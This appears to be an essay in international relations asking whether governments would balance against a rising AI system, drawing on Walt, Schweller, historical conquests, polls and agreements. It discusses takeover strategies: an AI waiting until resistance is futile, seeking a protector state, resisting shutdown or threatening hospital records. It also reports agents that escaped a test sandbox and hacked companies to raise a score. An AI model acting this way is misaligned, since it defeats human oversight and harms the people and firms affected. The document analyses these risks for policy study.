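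The experiments are only a rough guide to Walt's factors. Shared identity is different from good intentions, as many civil wars show, and a laboratory participant has much less at stake than a defence minister. It is also unclear whether people would feel they shared an identity with an AI. They might, because an assistant learns from human writing and talks to people in their own language, or they might find it alien however well it talked. If they did feel a shared identity, they would probably find the AI less threatening. They might also be readier to trade with it, since Rousseau and Garcia-Retamero found that shared identity made people more cooperative on economic policy too.

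*Beyond Power Politics* recounts Michael Barnett's 1996 argument that theories like Walt's largely reduce threat to power, so that nations simply fear stronger nations. If governments behave this way, helpfulness would protect an AI system only until they noticed its power. Barnett's reading fits poorly with Walt's explanation of the Cold War, in which the stronger superpower attracted the richer allies. It is also nearly the opposite of Legro and Moravcsik's complaint that Walt lets beliefs override power. Critics would probably disagree less if Walt had given weights to his factors.

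### Four imagined systems

Step 3 describes one kind of AI, and other kinds would score differently. The table shows how officials would probably judge four imagined systems.

| System | Power | Proximity | Offence | Perceived hostility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A helpful assistant in every office | High, but officials credit it to the firms that own and use it | Low by territory, very high by access | Moderate, and also credited to others | Low |
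| A system that has seized one data centre | Low | High for the country where the building stands | Uncertain | High |
| A state's military AI | Part of the state's power | That of the state and its bases | High | That of the state |
| Software that copies itself without permission | Unknown | Low by territory, high by access | Depends on what it has entered | Unclear |

The argument describes the assistant, whose low score for hostility may be accurate but still misleading. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that a superintelligent AI could do harm without being hostile, by using up resources that people need while it pursues some other goal. They quote Stephen Hawking's comparison with somebody in charge of a hydroelectric project who floods an anthill despite having nothing against ants. Walt's factor can cover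 such a case, because a state that wants its neighbour's oil is dangerous whether or not it hates the neighbour. But an official who looked for malice in an AI system would miss the danger.

Suppose a system has locked the engineers out of a data centre in Sweden and threatens to erase hospital records if anyone cuts the power. It has far fewer resources than the assistant, but governments know where it is and what it threatens to do. The Swedish government would call in the police and the electricity company, and other governments would offer help and check their own data centres. This system would provoke the strongest reaction of the four and might be the easiest to defeat.

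A state's military AI could provoke balancing in the ordinary way, but against the state rather than the AI. Like Hendrycks and colleagues, Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) that a country falling behind in a race to superintelligence might attack its rival. They think the United States could build superintelligence without a serious risk of war between great powers only if its nuclear-armed adversaries had not "woken up" to what superintelligence meant, if Washington managed to mislead them about its progress, or if China thought its own chances of winning were good enough to make an attack unnecessary.

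A government that relied on either of the first two conditions would want its system to look less capable than it was. If the system had aims of its own, this secrecy would also protect the system, because foreign intelligence services would learn little about it.

Rendall and colleagues are less sure that a rival would attack. They write that superintelligence is still theoretical and that policymakers without concrete evidence of it will probably dismiss it as science fiction. China and the United States both have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either risking nuclear war to stop an activity that looks harmless. The United States did risk nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962, and Rendall and colleagues think a state could do so again if a rival's AI were plainly improving itself at great speed. Until then, complacency makes a preventive war less likely, but it may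 also lead governments to underestimate an AI that nobody controls.

Software that copies itself without permission is harder to classify. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) describes a powerful rogue AI as "a novel class of threat actor" that might be impossible to deter. Defence planners prepare for human enemies, whether states or groups, and so overlook such a system.

People have dealt with simpler software of this kind. The Conficker worm began to spread in late 2008 and soon infected millions of computers around the world. Microsoft, security researchers and the organisations that run internet domains formed a working group to block the addresses from which the worm would fetch its instructions. The blocking required cooperation in roughly a hundred countries. This effort largely stopped the worm's makers from using it, although more than a million machines were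 still infected two years later.

The working group did not have to decide whether Conficker was hostile, because copying itself onto other people's computers was reason enough to stop it. A self-copying AI would therefore meet opposition early, probably from engineers before foreign ministries took much interest. It would also be harder to stop, because it might change its own methods to get around the defences, whereas Conficker's makers had to release new versions.

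A capable AI might also look for a government to protect it. Rendall and colleagues quote a suggestion by the researcher Lukas Gloor that a superintelligence could send its source code and engineering instructions to foreign governments with little to lose, and promise to help them dominate the world. A government that accepted would have its own copy and a reason to keep others from destroying it. The AI would gain territory and perhaps an army, but other states would no longer see it as harmless. They would face an enemy much like those in Walt's history, though it might already be too strong for them.

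### Resistance without an alliance

Even if no alliance formed, the system could still meet opposition, as the Knights Templar did. Like the system, this military order was diffuse and helpful. By 1300 it had houses from Portugal to Cyprus, and kings used it as a bank. On 13 October 1307 the officers of Philip IV of France, acting on secret orders sent a month earlier, arrested Templars all over his kingdom. Philip had made no alliance against them, and he probably wanted their money more than he feared their power. That November the pope told other rulers to arrest Templars too, and in 1312 he dissolved the order.

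A government that has a system's data centres and developer on its territory has similar advantages. It can refuse a licence, order an inspection or have the electricity cut off, even for ordinary reasons such as unpaid tax. If most of the hardware were in the United States, whether Washington acted would depend on the sort of domestic politics Schweller describes, since American companies, agencies and voters would be among the system's users.

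One government has limited power to shut something down in other countries. The king of Portugal arranged for a new body, the Order of Christ, to take over the Templars' property there, and many of the old knights joined it. Similarly, if the US government shut down an AI system, copies in other countries might keep running under another company's name.

A host government might also decide to keep the system for itself. The British Parliament began to regulate the East India Company in 1773, and after the Indian rebellion of 1857 it used an Act to take over the Company's powers in India. No alliance of Indian rulers had managed to remove the Company. For people in Bengal, the Act replaced one foreign ruler with another. If a government took control of a powerful AI and kept it running, other countries would have to deal with a state that had the AI's abilities.

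A rising power may also fail to become dominant even if nobody opposes it. In the 1980s many Americans expected Japan's economy to overtake theirs. Nobody formed an alliance to prevent it, and Japan's growth stalled anyway. An AI system could likewise run short of hardware or lose its customers to a better system.

In *The Balance of Power in the Balance*, a review of four books, Nexon (2009) found strong evidence against the idea that a balance of power is the normal state of world politics. He also distinguished theories about why power is evenly spread from theories about why states try to offset a rival. Power could stay evenly spread among several AI systems because they grew at similar rates, even if no government had done anything about them. People could not rely on that, however, since the systems might grow at different rates or work together.

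Failures to balance can still do lasting damage. The reviewer of Schweller's book in E-International Relations suggests that underbalancing may help to explain how one state comes to dominate a system, and regrets that Schweller did not pursue the question. It is the central question for AI. Under step 5, the system *may* reach a decisive advantage unopposed, so the step requires only that failures to resist sometimes last long enough.

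### Whether a hostile act would come early enough

Perceptions of threat can change very quickly. In Schweller's account, Argentina and Brazil both did too little about Paraguay in the years before 1864, although both were much larger. Then in April 1865 Paraguay invaded Argentina, and within three weeks Argentina, Brazil and Uruguay had signed the Treaty of the Triple Alliance. They won the war, and Paraguay lost a large part of its population. MIRI gives the similar example of Winston Churchill, a lifelong anti-communist who sided with the Soviet Union as soon as Germany attacked it in June 1941.

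MIRI adds that a coalition makes its members more confident of winning, and that they may need this confidence before they commit their own resources. An attack by an AI system could therefore show each government that the system was dangerous and that other governments had seen the danger too.

This helps only if opposition can still succeed. Suppose, for example, that a system controls 5 per cent of the resources that matter and its share doubles every six months. After a year it has 20 per cent, and after about 19 months it passes 45 per cent, the point on Fiammenghi's security curve beyond which a coalition can no longer win. Governments would have seven months to respond to a hostile act committed after one year, but only one month if the same act came after eighteen months.

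The human enemies in these stories chose bad times to attack. Paraguay invaded Argentina before defeating Brazil, and Germany attacked the Soviet Union before defeating Britain. A patient AI system would avoid openly hostile acts until resistance could no longer stop it. Rendall and colleagues call it a fallacy that people could simply switch off a superintelligence if things went wrong, because it could break into critical systems to gain leverage or talk people into leaving it on.

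But a system might not be able to wait. Rendall and colleagues describe a possible security dilemma between people and AI, in which people fear that the AI will gain an advantage over them and the AI expects them to try to shut it down. Each side might then have an incentive to strike first, even if both would prefer to cooperate. A system that expected its developer to replace it within six months would also have to act soon, unless it could count on its successor to share its aims. Either pressure could bring about the conflict earlier, while governments could still win it. That would be dangerous for everyone nearby, but it would make the quiet rise in steps 4 and 5 less likely.

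Different copies might also make mistakes before the system as a whole was ready. Rendall and colleagues cite reports on a 2026 hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as evidence that AI systems already knowingly break rules to obtain a reward. OpenAI published a technical report on the incident, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published an investigation of the agents' behaviour. Publishing these reports was a sensible response to a security breach, but it would not by itself lead a foreign ministry to see an AI as an enemy.

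A small incident could even make people feel safer. If the developer corrected the fault and nothing else went wrong for two years, officials might conclude that the company could handle such problems. Rendall and colleagues worry that apparent success in giving AI the right aims could make governments complacent. They compare this to the way decades without nuclear war have led people to behave as though deterrence will never fail.

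If a hostile act did produce an alliance, governments would still have to keep it together. MIRI observes that coalitions last only as long as the threat does. In January 1815, with Napoleon in exile on Elba, Britain and Austria signed a secret treaty with France, their recent enemy, against their own allies Russia and Prussia. Napoleon landed in France on 1 March, and the allies declared him an outlaw twelve days later. They could act quickly because they still had large armies and all knew who he was. If an AI system backed down after its first hostile act, the alliance against it might weaken in a similar way, and the system could come back as a different company's product.

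## How governments and publics have responded so far

Governments have so far bought a great deal of AI and formed no alliance against it. They resemble several states that partnered with Napoleon, some of them for the land he offered, before outlawing him in 1815. Walt's theory explains little about such partnerships, because it covers only states that feel threatened.

### Joining for gain

Schweller argued in 1994 that states often bandwagon without being afraid of anyone. He used the word in its everyday sense of joining the side that looks likely to win, and he thought such behaviour was much more common than Walt allowed. Balancing requires large sacrifices, so most states avoid it if they can, while joining a winner usually requires little sacrifice and may bring a reward. Early successes also attract partners, who make further successes easier.

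Louis XIV used rewards to isolate the Dutch before he attacked them in 1672. He promised Charles II of England £225,000 a year and some Dutch territory, and he paid several German princes who had belonged to a league of Rhineland states. Sweden left an alliance against him and joined his side. Napoleon enlarged Bavaria, Baden and Württemberg with territory taken from smaller German states. In 1807, just after beating the Russians at Friedland, he offered the tsar Finland and European Turkey.

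Schweller thinks the coalition that finally defeated Napoleon formed only because Napoleon attacked his own allies and neutral states. If Schweller is right, a rising power that kept rewarding its partners might never face a coalition. An AI system that made money for its customers would be rewarding them every day, even if it had no strategy of doing so.

Partners who expect to gain can badly misjudge the danger. In 1940 the British ambassador in Moscow, Stafford Cripps, tried to persuade Stalin that German expansion threatened both Britain and the Soviet Union. Stalin answered that he saw no danger of Germany engulfing Europe, and that the old balance of power had oppressed the Soviet Union as well as Germany. Germany invaded the Soviet Union within a year.

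Schweller also describes states that join a movement because they think it is the wave of the future, as some poor countries did with communism during the Cold War. This is closer to how governments talk about AI, since few expect to use it to seize territory, but many fear being left behind.

### Newcomers and their local allies

Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers. Two years later he took the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, with an army in which Indigenous allies outnumbered Spaniards by at least fifty to one. The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo uses this conquest to challenge the assumption that an AI system would need more power than everyone else combined to take over the world. Cortés himself never had nearly that much power. In AI Impacts' *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, Kokotajlo warns that he is no historian and that a few cases prove nothing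 about AI. By the time of his later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he had read more history, but he said his overall opinion had not changed.

In the summer of 1520, after the Aztecs had driven the Spaniards out of Tenochtitlan and killed hundreds of them, the survivors retreated to Tlaxcala. The Tlaxcalans could probably have killed the rest. Aztec envoys proposed this, and Xicotencatl the Younger, a leading Tlaxcalan commander, wanted to accept. The other lords, who had been at war with the Aztecs for decades and had known the Spaniards for less than a year, refused.

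The Tlaxcalans were balancing by Walt's definitions, because they allied with a weaker newcomer against the power that threatened them most. Their reasons are uncertain, since much of the evidence comes from Spaniards who, as Gardiner writes in *The Aztec Empire*, presented the conquest as a just war. The Tlaxcalans also later had reason to exaggerate their loyalty, to claim privileges from the Spanish crown. They won some privileges, but both they and the Aztecs lived under Spanish rule for the next three centuries.

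The East India Company rose with similar help. At Plassey in 1757, Mir Jafar, one of the nawab of Bengal's own commanders, held back his troops in return for the throne. His defection fits Schweller's account of joining for profit well. The Company removed him three years later, when he could not pay what he had promised.

Larger states made the same choice for mixed reasons. Between 1790 and 1792 the Marathas and the nizam of Hyderabad fought beside the Company against Tipu Sultan of Mysore, a neighbour they both feared, and the three allies divided half his territory. The nizam joined the Company again in 1799, when it killed Tipu and broke up his kingdom. By then the nizam had also agreed to pay for a Company force stationed in Hyderabad, and in 1800 he covered the bill by giving the Company the land he had gained in both wars. The Marathas went to war with the Company in 1803 and lost,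 and their last peshwa, or chief minister, surrendered in 1818.

These rulers knew the Company was dangerous. Around 1780 the Marathas, Hyderabad and Mysore had agreed to fight it together, but the Company won over the nizam of Hyderabad by returning a district it had taken, and then made a separate peace with the Marathas. Each ruler had a neighbour who seemed more dangerous that year than the Company. Conditions in Mexico and India differed from any AI case in important ways, most obviously because smallpox killed a large part of the Aztec population during the war. But in both conquests it was enough that the local powers feared somebody else more than the newcomer, even if they recognised the newcomer as a threat.

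### Whether adopting AI is bandwagoning

Walt uses "bandwagoning" only for siding with a source of danger, not for every alignment with a strong power. By this definition, a health ministry that buys an AI system to shorten waiting lists is not bandwagoning, and neither are the millions of people who have connected personal agents to their accounts, because they see no danger in the systems they use. Schweller's looser definition fits these cases better, but he had in mind governments that knew they were choosing a side.

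Some officials describe AI in terms of power. In June 2026 Britain's technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said the government was "determined to win for Britain on AI" and called the technology an engine of both economic and hard power (*Liz Kendall's speech at AI Adoption Summit*, 2026). The Pentagon announced an "AI-First" strategy in January, according to the newsletter *Also, a new open letter advocating for pro-human values*, and in March it demonstrated Project Maven, a system that gathers information, recommends actions and can control military forces.

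In Walt's terms, these governments are building up their own strength against other states. If a system they bought had aims of its own, they would be helping it much as the Tlaxcalans helped Cortés, to deal with an enemy they already had. The theory would then predict support for the rising AI, because a government that seriously feared China would want the best AI it could get.

Governments without leading developers have also competed for access. Manthorpe, in *Andy Burnham's AI Question*, describes "a major panic" among AI thinkers outside the United States when the Trump administration cut off access to Fable, one of Anthropic's most capable models. They feared depending on Washington and wanted more AI under their own control. Chatham House's *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (2026) advised Britain's next prime minister to build up national strengths and alliances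 that would give the country leverage as a middle power. In April, the technology secretary had called for more support for British firms, a plan for AI hardware and work with allies, according to Caithness Business' *Britain must secure greater control and leverage over AI* (2026). AI is already a reason for countries to cooperate, but these partners want to secure a supply of it.

Adoption would be bandwagoning in the strict sense if officials thought a system was dangerous and gave it more control anyway, because they hoped it would treat their country well or believed resistance was useless. None of the officials above has said anything like this. The practical effect may be the same, however, since a ministry's payments buy the same amount of computing whether it sees no danger or has given up resisting.

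### What people tell pollsters

Many people are more worried than these policies suggest. In late September 2026, AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's research institute NORC, interviewed 2,140 American adults. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports that 64 per cent thought AI was developing too quickly and 8 per cent too slowly. Among Democrats, 76 per cent thought it was developing too quickly, as did 54 per cent of Republicans. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, report that about eight in ten people called it "extremely" or "very" important for the government to keep AI under human control. Nearly as many said this about protecting workers, but slightly less than half did about competing with China.

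These answers are hard to translate into Walt's factors. People who think AI is developing too quickly may be worried about its growing power, but they may also mean that schools and employers cannot keep up. Those who want human control could fear machines with their own aims, or a company that lets software decide who gets a loan. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told the reporters that his main concern was losing his job to self-driving lorries. Respondents also rated each goal separately, so they did not have to say how much economic growth they would give up for human control, or whether they would accept a Chinese lead.

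International surveys tend to use even broader questions. In early 2025 the Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries, not including China, how they felt about the increased use of AI in daily life. A median of 34 per cent were more concerned than excited, 16 per cent were more excited than concerned, and 42 per cent were equally concerned and excited. Half of Americans were mainly concerned, compared with 16 per cent of South Koreans. Pew also found that people were much less likely to trust the United States or China than the European Union to regulate AI well, which is a problem for any coalition that Washington and Beijing would have to lead.

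Governments do not always share the public's worries about AI. Ortutay and Sanders report that President Trump has opposed slowing AI down because he thinks China would gain an advantage. He therefore ranks the danger of losing ground to China above the danger from AI, while most people in the poll ranked them the other way round. In the poll, 67 per cent disapproved of how he was handling AI, but 39 per cent trusted neither party to do a good job, so voters who wanted a change had no obvious party to choose.

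The agreement between parties may not last either. PsyPost's *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* describes evidence that attitudes to AI policy are starting to follow existing political loyalties. Guggenheim (2026) reported in *AI & Tech Brief* that by July 2026 a moratorium on data centres was becoming a mainstream idea among Democrats in Congress. Voters can oppose data centres for many reasons, including electricity bills and noise, but a moratorium would limit the computing capacity available to an AI system even if none of its supporters considered AI an enemy.

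### Whether robots make people feel more united

Reagan expected an alien threat to make people forget their differences. In *Could a Rising Robot Workforce Make Humans Less Prejudiced?*, the psychologists Jackson, Castelo and Gray (2020) tested whether robots have a similar effect. They ran six studies of Americans, most of them recruited online, to see whether thinking about robot workers increased "panhumanism", a feeling of closeness to all other people, and whether this reduced prejudice.

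| Study | Participants | What they did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 181 | Rated how anxious robots and various groups of people made them | Those more anxious about robots were slightly less prejudiced |
| 2 | 323 | Read that robots were taking jobs, or that this was a myth | Small drops in two measures of prejudice; a third was not significant |
| 3 | 599 | Rated minorities as in-laws, doctors or leaders; half also rated a robot | Ratings of people were about 8 points higher out of 100 in the robot group |
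| 4 | 729 | Shared out bonuses averaging $100 in an imaginary community, with or without robot members | The gap between white and Black workers fell from $4.67 to $1.29 |
| 5 | 583 | Wrote about robots, an anxious moment or breakfast, then sorted groups of people into "mine" and "other" | The robot group put one more group with their own, but showed no overall drop in prejudice |
| 6 | 607 | Read that robots might soon marry people and run for office, or read a neutral text | More panhumanism, and ratings of minorities about 5 points higher |

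The effect averaged about a quarter of a standard deviation across the studies, so a typical person who had been thinking about robots was more tolerant than roughly 60 per cent of those who had not. The effect was similar for white, Black and Hispanic participants in the sixth study.

Some of the study designs make the effect look more impressive than it is. In the third study, participants first considered a humanoid robot as a son-in-law, which might make almost anyone else seem better. In the sixth, they read a text that had them consider how they might feel about other humans if robots became common, which comes close to suggesting the answer. The fourth study is more convincing because participants had to divide a budget, although the money was imaginary.

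Jackson, Gray and Castelo (2020), in *Why having robot co-workers might make you less prejudiced*, compared their findings to the film *Independence Day*, in which humanity unites against invading aliens. But in their data from 37 countries, explicit prejudice had grown more in the countries that automated fastest over 42 years, partly because unemployment rose there. The Association for Psychological Science's *Automation Fuels Anti-Immigration Fears* describes research in which people who saw automation as a threat to jobs were also more hostile to immigrants.

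No one seems to have directly replicated the six studies. The closest later work, *AI Experience Predicts Identification with Humankind*, reports four studies in which people who used AI more often identified more strongly with humanity. One study controlled for age, education and international travel, but frequent users may still differ from others in ways the researchers did not measure.

Jackson and colleagues suggest that the result depends on how people picture the machines. People who think of robots as another social group may feel closer to other humans, while those who think of automation as an economic change, like self-checkout tills, may see other people as competitors for the remaining jobs. A general-purpose assistant is somewhere between the two, since it talks like a person but is introduced as office software. Feeling slightly warmer towards immigrants also requires far less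 trust than telling a rival government where one's data centres are.

### The developers' own warning

AI developers have been more specific about the danger. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped from a locked test environment, reached the open internet and hacked at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to get a better score on a cybersecurity test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused its model training. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said afterwards that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" to give society time to prepare.

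A week later, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They wanted the American government to help build the tools for slowing AI down if that ever became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They also asked it to support an international effort to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in MLex, 2026, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*). By early August the letter had 1,324 signatures, including those of OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Ilya Sutskever of Safe Superintelligence (Willison, 2026). OpenAI backed the letter too, writing that AI development might one day accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it (quoted in Zvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

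The letter is mainly about one of Walt's four factors, aggregate power, and how fast it might grow once AI does most of the research. The signers named neither a hostile system nor a rival state. They asked for tools rather than a slowdown, so the letter commits nobody to act. The tools would still be useful, because a government that wanted to slow AI in an emergency would need a way to check that others were doing the same, and it could not develop one in a week. The timing suggests that the escape helped the letter's cause, but organisers rarely collect over a thousand signatures in seven days, so the letter was probably already under way.

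Axios compares the companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma. Each might prefer that they all slow down, but a company that slowed down alone would lose customers and staff to the others. This is why the signers turned to a government. Countries face the same problem, but there is no government above them to turn to.

People in the industry also warned about states that year. Nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees signed a letter urging their companies not to loosen limits on military use, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. They were worried about what the American armed forces might do with AI. In the same weeks as "Pacing the Frontier", Amodei warned that authoritarian governments might build more powerful models than the United States, as Willison recounts. An official following all these warnings would have heard AI itself, the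 Pentagon and China each described as the danger.

### The Manchester Compact and other agreements

Manthorpe reported that Andy Burnham and his team did not see AI as a priority in itself when he was about to become Britain's prime minister that summer. On 30 November, Burnham told a parliamentary committee that the world was approaching a "dangerous tipping point", after which AI might improve itself in ways that people could not fully understand or be sure of controlling. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out his plan. In 2027 Britain will chair the G20, a group of the largest economies that includes the United States, China and Russia, and he wants its members to agree on a "Manchester Compact".

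Burnham had just received a letter from the heads of the AI Security Institute. They warned that nobody knew how to ensure that a model "consistently acts as its developers intend" (Faisal, 2026, *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*). They added that there was no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would work on more capable systems. Burnham also spoke to Amodei and to Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind that weekend.

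The Compact would rest on four principles. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check developers' work, and the public should be confident that AI serves good purposes and stays out of the hands of bad actors. The first principle treats the AI system itself as a possible danger, which is unusual in a proposal from a head of government. This is close to Walt's factor of perceived intentions, although Burnham worries that nobody can be sure what a system will do and does not claim that any system is hostile.

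Burnham has not yet said what members would have to do. The AI Security Institute is to publish proposed standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, and he has offered the institute's testing services to other countries. The G20 cannot make binding law, so even an agreed Compact would depend on each government to enforce it.

Britain's firmer commitments concern human attackers. Burnham said that an attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits, had probably involved AI tools. His government promised £500 million for testing AI and strengthening defences, and a law requiring essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours. These measures, and the change of encryption that American and British agencies urged two days later, are internal balancing that would be worth doing even if no AI ever had aims of its own.

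The Compact would join several earlier texts on the control of AI:

| Agreement | Danger it addresses | Closest of Walt's factors | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 (28 countries, including the United States and China, and the EU) | Advanced models that people misuse or cannot control | Offensive capability, intentions | Cooperation on identifying risks; nothing binding |
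| EU AI Act, 2024 | Models whose capabilities could cause large-scale harm | Offensive capability | Developers must assess and reduce serious risks and report incidents, or face fines |
| Biden–Xi statement, November 2024 | AI in the command of nuclear weapons | Offensive capability | People keep control of the decision to use them; no inspections |
| UN General Assembly resolution, August 2025 | AI's risks in general, outside military use | None in particular | A panel of 40 scientists and a regular dialogue between governments |
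| Manchester Compact, proposed for 2027 | AI that improves itself beyond human control | Aggregate power, intentions | Not yet decided |

The Biden–Xi statement shows that the United States and China can agree on human control where losing it would plainly be bad for both. But the statement covers only each country's use of AI in its own forces, and neither had to give up anything it wanted. The EU's law requires much more, and its code of practice for the most capable models lists loss of control among the risks that developers should assess. But those developers are mostly American or Chinese, so European governments were largely restricting other countries' companies. The American government has openly opposed stronger international rules. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, a White House adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected centralised control and global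 governance of AI.

None of these agreements is an alliance in Walt's sense. Their members have not promised to help each other against an AI system, and the agreements don't cover what would happen if one escaped from a data centre in a member state. They are more like public health rules, which require countries to report outbreaks and share information about them. MIRI's proposed coalition would go much further by requiring its members to prevent anyone from building superintelligence by unsafe methods.

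### Worry without an alliance

One explanation for this record is that AI does not yet seem threatening enough for governments to balance against it. They sign statements that commit them to little, spend money on defences they needed anyway, and keep buying the systems they say worry them. This is what the argument about a helpful, diffuse AI predicts. People have complaints about AI, but the officials who could form an alliance against it do not see it as an enemy.

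Another possibility is that concern is growing in ways that Walt's theory does not count. He studied alliances, so regulation, safety testing and arms-control talks would hardly show up in his tables. Burnham went from having no particular interest in AI to proposing a global agreement within about five months. Someone looking only for mutual-defence treaties would miss this change, just as Levy and Thompson's count of alliances missed the German and Chinese fleets.

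A third possibility fits American policy better than either. Walt argued that states ally against whatever threatens them *most*. A president could be seriously worried about AI and still refuse to slow it down because China worried him more. On this view, there is no fixed level of threat at which states would act against AI, and even a large increase in fear of AI would change nothing if fear of China grew equally fast. The nizam of Hyderabad was in this position in 1790, when he knew the Company was dangerous but feared his neighbor Tipu more.

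Telling these explanations apart requires looking at what governments give up. Better defences against hacking don't distinguish between them, because they also work against human attackers. It would be more informative if a government limited its own leading developer's use of AI in research while a foreign competitor carried on, because a government that saw AI as merely a useful product, or feared the competitor more than AI, would have no reason to do so. Keeping staff trained to run a power grid without AI would be weaker evidence, because they would also be useful in an ordinary breakdown.

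Reactions to incidents would also help show which explanation is right. OpenAI's agents attacked two outside companies without anyone telling them to, and the main consequences were a pause by the developer and more support for slowing down. If governments responded to similar incidents in 2027 by imposing limits, and made them stricter each time, concern would clearly be building. If officials treated every incident as a fault for the company to fix, the first explanation would seem more likely.

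The third explanation could be tested if relations between Washington and Beijing improved. If both governments then restrained their AI developers, that would suggest that AI had been their second-greatest worry all along. If they didn't, they had probably never been very worried about it. Countries that use a lot of AI but have no powerful enemy, such as New Zealand, offer a rougher test today, although they have no leading developers to restrain.

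Arms control between enemies can also involve real sacrifices. Under the December 1987 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union to eliminate their medium-range missiles, American inspectors lived for years outside a missile factory at Votkinsk, in the Urals, and Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Each government still regarded the other as its main rival. If Chinese inspectors were living outside a data centre in Texas and American inspectors outside one in Guizhou, it would be hard to argue that the two governments saw AI as just another product, even if they never signed an alliance.
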